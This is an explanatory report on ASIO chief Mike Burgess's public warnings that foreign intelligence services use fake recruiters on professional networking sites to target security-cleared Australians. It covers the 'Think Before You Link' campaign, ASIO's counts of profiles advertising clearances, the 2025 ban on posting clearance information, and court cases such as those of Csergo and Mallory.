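# Mike Burgess's warnings about online espionage against security-cleared Australians, and the role of AI

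## Burgess, ASIO and the "Think Before You Link" campaign

Mike Burgess is the head of the Australian Security Intelligence Organisation (ASIO), Australia's domestic security service. Since 2020 he has publicly warned that foreign intelligence officers search professional networking sites for Australians with access to government secrets, then approach them while posing as, for example, recruiters or consultants. Since 2024 he has also said that artificial intelligence will make these approaches more numerous and more personal. He usually doesn't name the site, but the press assumes he means LinkedIn. ASIO's main public effort against the practice is an awareness campaign, "Think Before You Link", which it launched in November 2020.

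Burgess's background is in the technical side of intelligence. He has a degree in electronics engineering, according to a profile that accompanied the Lowy Institute's *Offensive cyber and the people who do it*. He entered the profession in the mid-1990s by answering a newspaper advertisement that gave almost no clue to the employer, as he recounted in *Statement from Mike Burgess on appointment as Director-General of Security* (2019). He had joined Australia's signals intelligence agency, now the Australian Signals Directorate, which SpyCast (2022), an American podcast on intelligence, compares with Britain's GCHQ and the American NSA. He became its deputy director for cyber and information security and also worked as chief information security officer of the telecommunications company Telstra, as Australian Defence Magazine reported. He ran the directorate from January 2018 and has led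 ASIO as Director-General of Security since September 2019.

ASIO works against terrorism, sabotage, foreign interference and espionage, which is the theft of Australian information or capabilities for another country. It investigates and advises but cannot arrest or charge anyone, which is the job of police and prosecutors. ASIO can therefore break up a spying operation without a trial, and much of what the public knows about its cases comes from Burgess's speeches, which usually don't name the people or countries involved.

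### Who holds a security clearance

A security clearance is an official finding, after vetting, that a person may have access to classified information up to a stated level. The Australian Government Security Vetting Agency (AGSVA), part of the Department of Defence, does most of the vetting. Its officers look for honesty, trustworthiness, maturity, tolerance, resilience and loyalty, and for signs that someone is unduly open to influence or coercion. AGSVA's *Security clearance definitions* sets out four levels. The table lists them with the median time a case took in the year to 26 November 2026 (AGSVA 2026).

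| Level | Ongoing access | Median days to process |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Up to Protected | 21 |
| Negative Vetting 1 | Up to Secret, with temporary access to Top Secret in some circumstances | 70 |
| Negative Vetting 2 | Up to Top Secret | 105 |
| Positive Vetting | Up to Top Secret, including some material under extra restrictions | 184 |

In November 2025 the Australian Department of Defence (2025) announced that Top Secret-Privileged Access had replaced Positive Vetting as the highest of these levels. Agencies had each run Positive Vetting a little differently, which slowed people who moved between them. A single authority inside ASIO now handles the new clearance, and people who hold Positive Vetting clearances will move to it over several years. ASIO therefore both vets the people with the most sensitive access and investigates the spies who look for them.

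Clearances are common. AGSVA's *Annual Update 2020–21* (2021) reports 344,014 active clearances at 30 June 2021, down from 414,070 a year earlier, mostly because the agency had cleaned up its data and cancelled old cases. The largest sponsors included the Department of Defence, defence companies, the tax office and Services Australia, which pays welfare benefits, so clearance holders are not all soldiers or intelligence analysts. Demand from the defence industry rose by 30 per cent in 2020–21. Defence told the national auditor, the ANAO, that it had completed more than 75,000 clearances in 2023–24, up from 61,339 in 2020–21. Those yearly figures include renewals and refusals, so adding them to the 2021 total would not give a current one.

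A clearance listed on a public profile helps foreign intelligence services find people worth targeting. Australia has a great many public servants and contractors, most of whom know nothing worth stealing, and a clearance identifies the ones the government trusts with secrets. Writing "NV2" beside a job title tells every stranger on the site that the holder may read Top Secret material, and roughly on what subject. A clearance is only permission, and does not prove what its holder has seen. In a March 2021 speech that The Market Online reported, Burgess said that a group of foreign spies, whose country he did not name, had recruited an Australian clearance holder with access to sensitive information. He said ASIO had since removed the spies.

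### Why ASIO began to speak in public

Heads of ASIO before Burgess rarely spoke outside closed briefings. He had already been more open at the Signals Directorate, where he argued that openness dispels myths and helps to attract recruits, according to The Conversation's *New ASIO head Mike Burgess is moving from one security agency to another*. At ASIO, he began giving an annual public speech on the threats to Australia, the Annual Threat Assessment, in February 2020. In the first speech, published in The Strategist as *ASIO director-general's annual threat assessment* (2020), he said he wanted to get beyond "the bureaucratic language of annual reports" and explain what the threats were and why they mattered. A year later, in ASIO's *Director-General Opening Statement* (2021), he gave senators a more practical reason, that "awareness is the first line of defence".

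That reason applies especially to online recruitment, because ASIO cannot read every private message sent to clearance holders, and the person who receives an approach is often the first who could notice it.

In the first assessment, Burgess said that more foreign intelligence officers and their proxies were operating in Australia than at the height of the Cold War, as InDaily's *More spies in Australia now than during Cold War* (2020) reported. Only ASIO's own files could confirm this comparison.

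Burgess delivered the sixth assessment, *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2025*, at ASIO's headquarters to an official audience that included the Attorney-General, members of parliament's intelligence committee, foreign diplomats and military chiefs. He presented it as the first to look ahead, where earlier ones had dealt with past and present threats. A listener therefore has to ask whether each claim is a report of something ASIO has seen or a forecast of something it expects.

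Burgess gave the seventh Annual Threat Assessment in June 2026. The Strategist's *Many, varied audiences for ASIO's Annual Threat Assessment* (2026) identifies several audiences besides the general public, including clearance holders, journalists, potential ASIO recruits and foreign intelligence services. Burgess disclosed that one of those services had used a consultancy as cover to cultivate a clearance holder, who then helped ASIO confront the intelligence officer. His speeches have also become more frequent. *Australian Security Intelligence Organisation on Warning Time in the Current Strategic Era* (Corera, Bassi and Taylor, 2025) counts three major ones in 2025. The speeches serve as warnings and deterrents, and partly as advertisements for ASIO, which chooses the cases they include.

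### The campaign of November 2020

ASIO launched "Think Before You Link", its first public awareness campaign, on 17 November 2020. It had previously raised the subject in an annual report. In the campaign's short film, a foreign spy seeking classified information poses as a corporate recruiter named "Emily" and contacts a man named Jack. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, described the main audience as government staff and defence contractors with clearances. But Burgess called the message "a cautionary tale for all Australians", since a company's research can also be worth stealing.

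Burgess said ASIO wanted people to think about what they posted, be discreet about their access and report approaches that worried them. It was not telling them to leave social media or professional networking sites, which he accepted as part of how people live and work.

The detailed advice follows from that. The law firm Nyman Gibson Miralis summarised it in NGM's *Foreign spies are trying to recruit Australians online*. ASIO tells people to leave their clearance off a public profile, to give the least detail about a sensitive job that they can manage with, and to send a CV only to contacts they have verified. It lists these signs that an approach may be false:

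- the offer is too good to be true
- the "opportunity" has little depth or detail
- the sender flatters
- the sender presses for a quick answer
- an invitation to a foreign country follows

Many honest recruiters also flatter and hurry people, so no single item on the list proves much. The vaguer offers are the easiest to spot, but a better-prepared spy, or one who uses AI to prepare, would be least likely to send them. ASIO also asks people to consider their own state of mind, because overwork, a lost job, a recent retirement or a wish for more respect can make an odd offer look reasonable.

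Kevin Mallory, a former CIA officer, is a real example of what the film dramatises. A Chinese intelligence officer claiming to represent a think tank messaged him on LinkedIn, and Mallory later sold the officer classified American defence information. A jury convicted him in 2018, and a judge sentenced him to 20 years in prison in 2019. Unlike the anonymous cases in Burgess's speeches, this one was tried in open court. It shows that contact on a networking site can lead to the sale of secrets, though one American conviction cannot show how often that happens in Australia. Mallory had already left the CIA when he was approached, and ASIO's advice on reporting covers former clearance holders as well as current ones.

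Australian law gives people another reason for caution. The University of Queensland's *You could break espionage laws on social media without realising it* (2021) uses the Mallory case to introduce the offence of preparing for espionage, which lets police step in before anyone has passed on a secret. It argues that merely connecting with a foreign spy could count as preparation, especially if a conversation follows. This is a legal argument about how broadly the offence could be read, but it suggests that someone who answers "Emily" may risk prosecution as well as their clearance.

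### The British original

Mike Burgess said at the launch that ASIO was working with partners in the United Kingdom, the United States and New Zealand, which had developed similar campaigns. He did not mention Canada, the other member of the Five Eyes intelligence-sharing alliance with Australia and these three countries. Christopher Burgess, a retired CIA officer, reviewed the Australian materials for the American site ClearanceJobs and found posters, briefing packs and a four-point rule: recognise the profile, realise the potential threat, report it to a security manager, and remove it from your network. The same four Rs appear in an FBI leaflet and a British pack from NPSA, both titled *Think before you link*. Australia seems to have adapted the British design, as parts of the NPSA pack carry a copyright date of 2018.

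Britain nonetheless held its own big launch after Australia's, in April 2021, when the government's Chief Security Officer introduced the campaign across the Civil Service. Security and behavioural scientists at the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) had created the campaign. According to CPNI's *Think Before You Link* (2021), it reached more than 450,000 civil servants. Press coverage raised visits to the campaign's website by 3,630 per cent on a month earlier, and people downloaded the videos more than 1,100 times the following day. A short run of LinkedIn advertising brought over 85,000 views. The team was proudest that the television quiz *Have I Got News for You* had mocked the campaign.

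All of these numbers measure attention. None of them shows that a civil servant refused a stranger's request or removed a clearance from a profile, although the Security Institute's *Professionals are advised to 'Think Before You Link'* describes the campaign as an effort to change behaviour. The percentage is also given without the initial number of visitors, and traffic to a little-visited page can grow thirty-seven-fold after one day of press coverage. In May 2022 an app followed, to help users spot and report fake profiles. In its announcement of the app, the University of Portsmouth (2022) said such profiles had targeted over 10,000 British nationals in the previous year, a figure that measures the scale of the problem rather than the effect of the response.

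Neither ASIO nor its British counterpart appears to have published an evaluation of how the campaign affected people's behaviour. A fair test would compare staff before and after the campaign, or staff who had and had not seen the materials, perhaps by sending both groups a harmless fake invitation and counting who accepted. Reports of suspicious contacts would be a less reliable measure, because they rise both when people grow more alert and when spies grow more active. AAP's *Public servants warned over social media security risk* reported that in 2025 Burgess found more than 35,000 Australians on one site whose profiles indicated access to sensitive information. A count made nearly five years after the launch cannot by itself show whether the campaign failed or whether the figure would otherwise have been higher. As well as trying to persuade people, the government has tightened the restrictions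 on posting clearance information online, in 2026 security rules announced by the Australian Department of Home Affairs.

### Reporting an approach

Clearance holders must tell their security manager about a suspicious approach and fill out a contact report, as a notice from the Australian Department of Defence (2025) reminded them. They must also disclose many other things, from a new mortgage to a change of religion. The list in AGSVA's *Reporting changes* includes contact with foreign nationals that is suspicious, unusual, persistent, regular or ongoing, and involvement with anyone who may be a security concern.

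The second category matters more online than it may seem, because a fake recruiter can have an Australian name and a Sydney office. Someone who reported only obvious foreigners would miss that recruiter. The Victorian Government's protocol covers this by requiring staff to report suspicious, unusual or persistent contact with anyone. Its warning signs include an excessive interest in a person's work or private life and an introduction to someone else with the same interest.

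These reports matter a great deal because the government dropped part of its plan for an automatic alternative. The new vetting system was meant to assess clearance holders continuously, and its designers also wanted it to gather more data automatically, including from social media. According to the ANAO's audit, the government dropped continuous assessment in November 2023 on Defence's recommendation.

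People without a clearance have had their own way to report since early 2022, when ASIO set up an online portal for Notifiable Incidents, Threats and Reportable Observations (NITRO), according to NGM's *ASIO's NITRO portal*. ASIO asks them to try their employer's security manager first, and to use the portal if there is no manager or the manager does not resolve the matter. They can also call the National Security Hotline. In either case, ASIO advises them to stop replying to the profile and to send its web address, a screenshot of the message and a short explanation of what seemed wrong.

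## How many people advertise their clearances online

Burgess has given three public counts of Australians whose online profiles point to secret work. The headline figures were about 17,000 in 2023, 14,000 in 2024 and more than 35,000 in 2025. But ASIO counted a much broader group in 2025, and the number of people who openly declare a clearance seems to have fallen sharply.

### The three counts

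| Speech | Where ASIO looked | What the profiles showed | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | The best-known professional networking sites | A security clearance | Nearly 16,000 |
| | | Work in the intelligence community | 1,000 more |
| February 2024 | One site | A clearance or intelligence work | 14,000 |
| July 2025 | One site | Access to sensitive and potentially classified information | More than 35,000 |
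| | | Work in the defence sector | About 7,000 |
| | | Work on AUKUS | Close to 400 |
| | | A security clearance | Nearly 2,500 |
| | | Work in the national security community | 1,300 |

ASIO made the 2023 count to check whether its warnings were getting through. Burgess said he had asked his team to "quickly scan" the sites, Information Age reported. The magazine also gives a figure of 22,000 for 2021, but does not quote Burgess on it or explain how ASIO arrived at it.

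A year later, in *ASIO Annual Threat Assessment 2024*, Burgess said that 14,000 Australians on a single site were "publicly boasting about having a security clearance or working in the intelligence community". Some identified themselves as intelligence officers. He also complained that people on important defence projects named their team, their program and the technologies they worked with, but he did not say how many did this.

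Burgess gave the 2025 figures on 31 July in the Hawke Lecture, an annual lecture at the University of South Australia, and Cyber Daily's *ASIO boss confirms multiple defence industry companies targeted by foreign espionage* (2025) quotes them at length. The total of more than 35,000 covers everyone whose profile indicates access to sensitive and potentially classified information, whether or not it mentions a clearance. The number of people who said they worked on AUKUS, the pact with Britain and the United States under which Australia is to get nuclear-powered submarines, rises from 400 to more than 2,000 if the count includes broader references to "submarines" and "nuclear".

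In his 2024 speech, Burgess referred to 14,000 "Australians" without saying who employed them. The Canberra Times called them "bureaucrats", and the opposition senator James Paterson called them government officials, but the figure could include contractors and people whose profiles still listed jobs they had left.

### Why 35,000 is not a rise from 14,000

In 2025, nearly 2,500 people declared a clearance and 1,300 claimed national security work. Together, these groups are the closest match to the 14,000 people in the 2024 figure. They total at most 3,800, or fewer if some people did both. The fall is about 73 per cent if ASIO searched the same site and used similar definitions. The real fall could be larger, because the 2025 category, "national security community", sounds wider than the 2024 category, "intelligence community".

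Burgess also said in the lecture, after giving the clearance and national security figures, that "these numbers have fallen since I first raised the alarm two years ago", though they still made his head spin (Dziedzic 2025, *'Spying at unprecedented levels'*). AAP reported that the home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the next day that the number of people declaring a clearance was down by 85 per cent. Burke was probably comparing the nearly 16,000 of 2023 with the nearly 2,500 of 2025, a fall of about 84 per cent. But the 2023 scan covered several sites and the 2025 scan covered only one, so ASIO would have found fewer people even if nobody had edited a profile. The 73 per cent figure avoids that problem.

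The speed of the fall is a little suspicious. If the 2021 figure is comparable, the number fell by roughly a third in the three years to February 2024, then by almost three-quarters in the next 17 months. Pressure from employers or a change in ASIO's search terms could explain the faster fall.

The groups Burgess described account for only about 13,000 of the 35,000 people, even if no one appears in two groups and the broader submarine and nuclear references are included. It is unclear why the other 22,000 or so were counted. They might have named a sensitive project, or only an employer that handles secrets, which would be much less careless.

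The wider category is still worth counting, because an engineer who deletes "NV2" from a profile but leaves in a description of submarine work reveals the information a spy would want. The figures show that fewer people list their clearances, but without an earlier count of the wider category, nobody can say whether people have become more discreet about their work.

There seems to be no count for 2026. The Department of Defence repeated the July figures in November 2025. Burgess's June 2026 threat assessment, which Gunaratna (2026) reproduces in *The changing Australian threat landscape*, contains no new count, though Burgess again called professional networking sites a cheap, low-risk way to recruit Australians.

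### What the counts cannot show

ASIO does not appear to have published its method for any of the three counts. Outsiders do not know which words it searched for, how it treated duplicate profiles or whether anyone checked the results by hand. Burgess has not said that ASIO compared the profiles with vetting records. Some people may have exaggerated their clearance, and others may have listed one that lapsed years ago. A false or outdated claim can still attract a spy, but it puts fewer secrets at risk.

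Australia had about 344,000 active clearances in 2021, so 16,000 profiles would be under 5 per cent of that total and 2,500 under 1 per cent. These proportions are rough, since the total is old and not every profile belongs to a current holder, but they suggest that most clearance holders were already not advertising their clearances online in 2023.

Outside evidence confirms that such profiles are easy to find and use. For *Fish in a barrel* (2024), the Australian security firm Dvuln searched Have I Been Pwned, a database of leaked account details, for 103 LinkedIn users who listed clearances. About 51 per cent had appeared in a data breach. One person's email address had appeared in 21 breaches, and password-stealing malware had infected the device of another, who held an NV2 clearance. Dvuln also found someone who advertised an NV1 clearance and progress towards an NV2. A stranger could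 write to that person posing as a member of the vetting team, and would know what to ask about. The study shows how someone could start with a clearance listed on a profile and build a larger file on its holder, but it gives no breach rate for people without clearances, so it does not show that clearance holders are unusually exposed.

None of the counts measures how many of these people a spy has contacted. Dziedzic reported that Burgess said in the Hawke Lecture that foreign services had targeted thousands of Australians through networking sites, including students, academics, politicians and business people. Burgess added that "the vast majority resist, report or ignore the approaches", but did not say what share had advertised a clearance. Many people in the groups he named would never have held one, so removing a clearance from a profile may make its owner harder to find without preventing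 an approach.

### Why people post them

People advertise clearances because employers pay for cleared staff. ClearanceJobs' *Is It Safe to Make Your Security Clearance Information Public* (2026) explains that many American professionals put a clearance on their CV or LinkedIn page because the jobs they want generally require one. Australians have much the same incentive. Vetting is slow, so a contractor who already has an NV2 can start work months before a rival who doesn't. A recruiter searching for "NV2" will also find only the candidates who mention it.

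Burgess has acknowledged this in every speech in which he gave a count. In 2023 he accepted that applicants might need to tell an employer about a clearance, but called it "reckless" to do so on a networking site, where they "may as well add 'high-value target' to their profiles". In 2024 he asked people who needed to market themselves to "be smart and be discreet". In practice that means mentioning the clearance only in direct contact with a verified employer, as Dvuln also recommends. Discreet candidates are at a disadvantage as long as others keep advertising, which is a good argument for a rule that applies to everyone.

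### From letters to a ban

The government first tried persuasion. By the February 2024 speech, Burgess had written to the heads of government agencies about the risk, according to The Canberra Times. Paterson wanted to go further and make people who advertised a clearance explain why they should keep it. In August 2025 Burke said that people would have to stay silent about their clearance on social media as a condition of having one. He argued that foreign spies should not be able to find their targets with "a simple Google search", and that people could best show they deserved future work by keeping secrets.

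On 7 October 2025, the secretary of Australia's Department of Home Affairs issued Direction 003-2025 under the Protective Security Policy Framework (PSPF), the federal government's security rules. According to the department's *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF*, agencies must have a specific policy that prohibits staff from publishing information online that "identifies or alludes to" their access to classified material, including the fact that they hold a clearance. Agencies must also expand their monitoring of the risk, and agency heads must comply with the direction. The wording covers more than the 2,500 people who declared a clearance and could cover many of the 35,000, depending on how strictly an agency reads "alludes to".

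AGSVA gives clearance holders a narrower rule. They must not display their clearance level on any social media platform, including LinkedIn and personal accounts. They must check their profiles regularly and remove any mention of it immediately. They are also responsible for what others publish about them. If a recruiter or colleague posts their clearance level, they must get it taken down, or report it if they can't.

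AGSVA treats a breach as an "unacceptable security risk" and a reportable security incident. It does not mention a fine or automatic loss of clearance in its notice. A recorded incident could presumably count against someone when their clearance is reviewed, but that is a milder consequence than Paterson proposed.

The framework that contains the ban is mandatory for most federal departments and agencies, while contractors must follow it where their contracts say so, according to the law firm Mallesons' guide *The Protective Security Policy Framework has been updated* (2025). State agencies must follow it when they handle federal classified material. The ban seems less likely to cover a former official whose clearance has lapsed but whose old profile still lists it, and ASIO's counts may well include such people.

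In 2024 Dvuln pointed out that the government had also published an online directory with the names and contact details of the private assessors whom the Australian Signals Directorate endorses to check the security of government systems. The firm reviewed 296 of the assessors and found 91 in past data breaches. It suggested limiting access to the directory to verified organisations.

### The $12.5 billion estimate

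In the Hawke Lecture, Burgess released an estimate that espionage cost Australia at least $12.5 billion in the 2023–24 financial year. The figure comes from the Australian Institute of Criminology's *The cost of espionage* (2025), which ASIO funded. It combines direct losses from state-backed cyber attacks, insiders and theft of intellectual property with what governments, businesses and universities spend on prevention and response.

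The study does not estimate the cost of online recruitment separately. Its closest estimate is the cost of insiders who work with a foreign state, at up to $324.8 million for businesses and $25 million for universities. These figures do not separate people recruited through networking sites from those recruited in other ways, so they cannot show how much harm comes from advertised clearances.

The itemised direct costs add up to about $4.1 billion. The remaining $8.4 billion, or two-thirds of the total, is prevention and response spending and the cost of cyber attacks on federal agencies. The institute did not itemise these costs because the calculations used sensitive and classified data.

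This is the strongest ground for the criticism in *ASIO's $12.5 billion espionage bill doesn't add up*, which objects that ASIO commissioned the research, supplied data for it and then used the result to defend its budget. The article also faults the researchers for treating disrupted plots, a small fraction of all espionage, as typical of the rest. Its complaint about "speculative scenarios" is weaker, because the institute modelled events such as a week-long shutdown of digital industries only for an estimate of costs that Australia may have prevented, which is separate from the $12.5 billion.

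The Strategist's *Espionage costs Australia more than $12.5 billion a year* defends the study as a "sophisticated estimate". The institute's researchers call their figure conservative because victims often fail to detect espionage and because some of the worst harm, such as a lost military advantage, can't be given a dollar value. Those are fair reasons to think the total leaves a lot out, but the costs it includes may still be wrong. The published direct costs are upper limits, each given as "up to" a certain sum.

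## How an online approach proceeds

Burgess gave his most detailed account of an online approach in February 2024, when he described a foreign spy unit that ASIO calls the "A-team", short for "Australia team". He said the unit treated Australia as its priority target, but did not name the country it worked for. According to Burgess, its members look for people on professional networking sites, offer them paid consulting work, and then ask for more sensitive information.

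### From a profile search to a trip abroad

The team starts by searching the sites for Australians with access to privileged information. The search requires almost no resources, and the people it finds cannot detect it. At this stage, their only protection is having left information off their profiles.

The spy then sends a message or friend request from a fake persona with an English-sounding name. Burgess listed Sophy, Amy, Ben and Eric as examples. The spies pose as consultants, head-hunters, local government officials, academics or think-tank researchers, and claim to work for invented companies such as "Data 31". A target who accepts gives the spy a private channel and makes the persona look more trustworthy to colleagues, who will see a shared contact.

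The Government of Canada's *Safeguarding our secrets* combines Canadian advice with a June 2026 bulletin from ASIO and its four Five Eyes partners. Its warning signs include a person who looks too young for their job title, a generic consultancy with no physical address, and a company website with broken links. Having contacts in common with the sender is little reassurance. The A-team has also used Australians it had already recruited to contact others, so even a message from a real acquaintance can be part of an approach.

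The spy usually offers thousands of dollars for reports on Australian trade, politics, economics, foreign policy, defence or security. The first report may contain nothing secret, but from it the spy learns how much the target knows and whether the target will take money from a stranger. The Five Eyes agencies warn that a foreign service can also combine unclassified details with more sensitive reporting. Real consultancies pay outsiders for analysis too, so this step is hard to recognise. The payment may reveal the deception, because the client stays unnamed and the money often comes from the account of someone the target has never met, according to the Government of Canada.

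The spy then offers extra money for "inside" or "exclusive" information. This should be the clearest warning, because an honest client may want a public servant's opinion but has no legitimate reason to buy unreleased government information. By then the target may already have taken money, which makes it harder to refuse or to tell a security manager.

The spies also try to move the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, where the networking site can't see it or end it by deleting the fake profile. Many honest people prefer such apps, so the move alone is weak evidence of spying. The last step Burgess described is an offer of an overseas trip to meet in person. A meeting lets the spy assess the target and give instructions without a written record, and a spy who stays outside Australia runs little risk of arrest there. A free trip abroad is a reason for suspicion when the job is part-time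 writing, which could be discussed by video call.

### Ian and Sophy

Burgess illustrated the method with what he called a real exchange from 2023. An Australian he named "Ian" received an unsolicited message from "Sophy from Data 31", who was looking for a part-time consultant with insights into trade, risk and foreign policy. Ian said he was interested and asked how the arrangement would work and what she wanted to know.

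Sophy wanted information that was not available online. She asked whether Ian had contacts in government and suggested that he not mention who he was working for. Even if Ian knew no secrets himself, he could question his contacts or introduce them to her. If he kept quiet about the job, he would not describe it to a colleague who might recognise the trick.

Ian eventually asked about pay. Sophy promised it would be very competitive, hinted at more for inside information, and tried to set up an all-expenses-paid meeting outside Australia. ASIO learned of the approach and stepped in before Ian disclosed any secrets. Burgess said the exchange "did not end well for Ian", without saying what happened to him. He also did not say how ASIO found out, and nothing in his account suggests that Ian reported the approach.

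### Why spies use it, and where it is weak

Burgess called online espionage "low-cost, low-risk, low-effort" and said spies could send hundreds of friend requests a day. The main expense is paying recruits for reports, which the Five Eyes agencies say earn them between a few hundred and several thousand dollars each. Spies can work from their own country, beyond the reach of Australian police, and send everyone much the same message.

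In a hypothetical example, a team that sent 200 requests a day for 250 working days would make 50,000 approaches a year. If one person in 1,000 agreed to write a report, the team would have 50 new sources. The method can therefore work even when almost everyone refuses.

Copied messages are easier to recognise. Once ASIO knows a pitch or a company name, it can warn likely recipients, as it did in a notice about the A-team sent across the public service. Messages that AI tailors to each person would be harder to catch this way.

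Online approaches take little effort, so spies can also try people who have never held a clearance. Burgess said the A-team's targets ranged from students and businesspeople to politicians and law enforcement officers. A student may know nothing secret now but take a government job later, and a businessperson may know someone who already has one.

The most serious case in the speech involved a former politician whom the team had recruited several years earlier. The politician proposed bringing a prime minister's relative into contact with the spies, but the plan did not go ahead. In a scheme that did go ahead, academics and political figures accepted a free trip to a conference overseas, where members of the A-team posed as bureaucrats and asked who had access to government documents. Within weeks, one academic was passing on information about Australia's security and defence priorities.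 An aspiring politician described his party's factions and named its rising members. Burgess did not say that any of these relationships began online, so the cases show whom the team wanted but not what a message on a networking site can achieve.

### ASIO confronts the team leader

In late 2023 the A-team's leader was talking online to an ASIO officer he thought was another Australian he was grooming. The officer eventually revealed himself, told the leader that ASIO knew who he was, and warned him to stop or face further consequences.

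Burgess said he made this public so that Australians would know what an approach looks like and the leader's superiors would learn that ASIO had identified the team, in case the leader had not told them.

Scott (2024), an adviser at the Australian National University's National Security College, explained that intelligence services have usually preferred to keep quiet about an operation they have uncovered, so they can limit the damage or feed it false information. ASIO gave up some of that advantage by going public. Scott also thought the private warning had evidently failed, since Burgess then issued a public one. That is plausible, because Burgess described the team as active "right now". But he also wanted to educate the public, which would have been a reason to speak even if the team had stopped.

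### Fake employers and later cases

By July 2025, spies were also getting targets to come to them. ASIO had detected fake companies advertising jobs on popular sites, according to Rintoul's paraphrase in *ASIO spy boss Mike Burgess warns espionage at 'unprecedented levels'*. The Guardian quoted Burgess on a related case. An Australian gave his employment details through a job site, and a supposed consultancy then emailed him to ask for information on AUKUS and the Indo-Pacific. It wanted "exclusive information" and the names of his professional contacts who worked on AUKUS. He became suspicious and told ASIO, which found that the consultancy was a front for a foreign intelligence service.

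People who answer a job advertisement make the first contact, so one of the usual warning signs, an unsolicited message, is absent. The advertisement also brings in CVs, which the Five Eyes agencies say recruiters rank by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. People who remove their clearance from their LinkedIn profile still reveal it if they list it in an application to a fake company.

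The June 2026 threat assessment, which Gunaratna reproduces, contains the case that best fits the A-team's method. A spy posing as a consultant contacted a clearance holder online and paid him for two reports on Australia's relations with its Pacific neighbours. She then offered money for inside information on AUKUS, including progress on the submarines, the other technologies in the pact, its budget and relations among the three governments.

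The clearance holder became suspicious and reported her. He gave ASIO the money he had earned, and its officers used his phone to call the woman in her home country. They told her to stop targeting Australians, and she hung up. ASIO then complained directly to her service. The man had completed two paid assignments before he reported her, which suggests that the early steps can seem ordinary even to someone with a clearance.

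Another case, from Burgess's Lowy Lecture in November 2025, resembles the later steps of an A-team approach, but there is no public evidence that it began online. SBS's *'Little did they know'* (2025) reports that spies from a country that claims it "does not spy on Australia" groomed several Australians for months. They arranged for one to travel by plane and then boat to a third country, where an ASIO officer met them instead. The spies had planned to hand over a list of the information they wanted, including on critical minerals and AUKUS, as Greene reported in *ASIO*. Neither of these accounts nor the summary in the Lowy Institute's *2025 Lowy Lecture* (2025) mentions how the spies first made contact.

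### What outsiders can check

Outsiders cannot check most of these stories because Burgess did not identify the countries or people involved. The World Socialist Web Site (2025), a Trotskyist outlet hostile to ASIO, complained that he brushed aside the lack of prosecutions for espionage and foreign interference, which would require definite evidence. It also quoted his reply that three people were then before the courts on espionage-related charges, but that Australia could not prosecute every case, especially when the spies were overseas. He added that cancelling a visa or sending ASIO officers to someone's door could work faster and cost less than a trial.

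According to Scott, Burgess withheld details because he wanted the A-team's service to know that ASIO had exposed it, but not how. In the politician's case, he suggested that Australia's newer espionage and foreign interference laws did not reach back far enough to cover what some of the people involved had done.

These reasons are sensible, but the secrecy would also make an exaggerated story hard to disprove. Because Burgess did not name the politician, people began guessing who it was, which could cast suspicion on any former politician, including those who did nothing wrong.

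International Intrigue's *Australia's spooks just dropped an explosive annual 'Threat Assessment'* reported that many commentators guessed the A-team was Chinese. Burgess has named China, Russia and Iran among the main countries spying on Australia, but he has not publicly linked China to the team. When China came up at the Lowy Lecture, he answered, "How do you know I wasn't talking about things China did?"

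The strongest official hint came on 3 June 2026, when ASIO and the other Five Eyes agencies attributed very similar methods to China's military intelligence services. Their bulletin describes fake consultancies, trial reports, extra pay for privileged information and a move to encrypted apps. It does not mention the A-team, and other services could use the same methods. China has repeatedly called such accusations "pure fabrication and malicious slander", according to Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026).

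MI5, Britain's domestic security service, had issued its own alert in November 2025 about recruiters on LinkedIn. New Zealand's security service, NZSIS, described the pattern in a 2024 case study, which its *Joint Five Eyes Bulletin* reprints. According to the case study, Chinese intelligence first asked for a harmless article and slowly moved to sensitive questions, so people had often shared too much before they realised. These agencies exchange intelligence, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be.

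Journalists have received similar offers. *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*, published by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), describes messages to ICIJ's own reporters. ICIJ had previously published an investigation of China's repression of critics abroad. Someone calling himself "William Harrison", supposedly from a Singapore consultancy, offered $300 for analytical articles. When he moved to WhatsApp, his account showed a Hong Kong number and a Chinese name.

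Another supposed consultant sent a link that resembled ones Chinese state-backed hackers had used to steal information. A fake consulting job can therefore also be used to hack someone's computer. The reporters saw these messages first-hand, but that does not prove intelligence officers sent them.

The best Australian evidence comes from a criminal trial. In November 2021 a woman who claimed to work for a Chinese think tank contacted Alexander Csergo, an Australian businessman in Shanghai, on LinkedIn (Bolza and Wark, *Australian businessman a Chinese spy asset, jury finds*). He wrote reports for two people he knew only as "Ken" and "Evelyn". Prosecutors accused him of taking cash for reports on subjects including AUKUS and critical minerals, and the court heard that he met the pair in empty cafes (Taipei Times, 2026). In March 2026 a Sydney jury convicted him of reckless foreign interference,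 the first conviction for that offence. In September he was sentenced to more than three years in prison (Taipei Times, *Australia jails man who compiled reports for China*, 2026).

The Csergo case confirms much of the method: contact on LinkedIn, a think-tank cover and paid reports. Like the Mallory case in the United States, it went before a jury. But Csergo was already living in China, so his handlers did not need to lure him abroad. The case also cannot show that the A-team exists or how often such approaches succeed.

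### When a reply becomes a crime

The Csergo verdict also shows that someone can commit a crime without passing on a secret or knowing for certain that the client is a spy. His reports were fake and plagiarised, and the jury found that he should have suspected that Ken and Evelyn worked for China's Ministry of State Security, according to Newsday (2026). Canada advises that recruiters may hide who they work for so that their targets can plausibly deny knowing, but in Australia that denial may not be enough to avoid conviction.

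Foreign interference is a separate offence from espionage. Sarah Kendall, then a doctoral candidate in law, explained the espionage rules in a 2021 University of Queensland article. A 2018 reform created 27 espionage offences, with penalties from 15 years to life in prison. Kendall wrote that someone who gave an employer's trade secrets to a foreign spy could be committing espionage even if they did not think the recipient was a foreign agent. The law's definition of national security covered diplomatic relations as well as defence, which matters when a fake consultant asks for a report on foreign policy. Academics had criticised the laws as too complex and too broad.

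Merely connecting with a spy might amount to preparing for espionage, an offence that carried up to 15 years in prison. Kendall thought the risk was greater if the person had access to any valuable information, found the contact even slightly suspicious, or handed over any information, even if it did not seem sensitive.

Kendall warned that people could commit this offence unwittingly, but also wrote that the circumstances must show an intention to engage in espionage later. That requirement should protect someone who only accepted Sophy's friend request and believed her story. The legal risk grows once she asks for non-public information and tells her target to keep the job quiet, because anyone who continues after that will find it harder to claim innocence. Kendall was describing the law as of January 2021, and when a reply becomes preparation would depend on the facts of the case.

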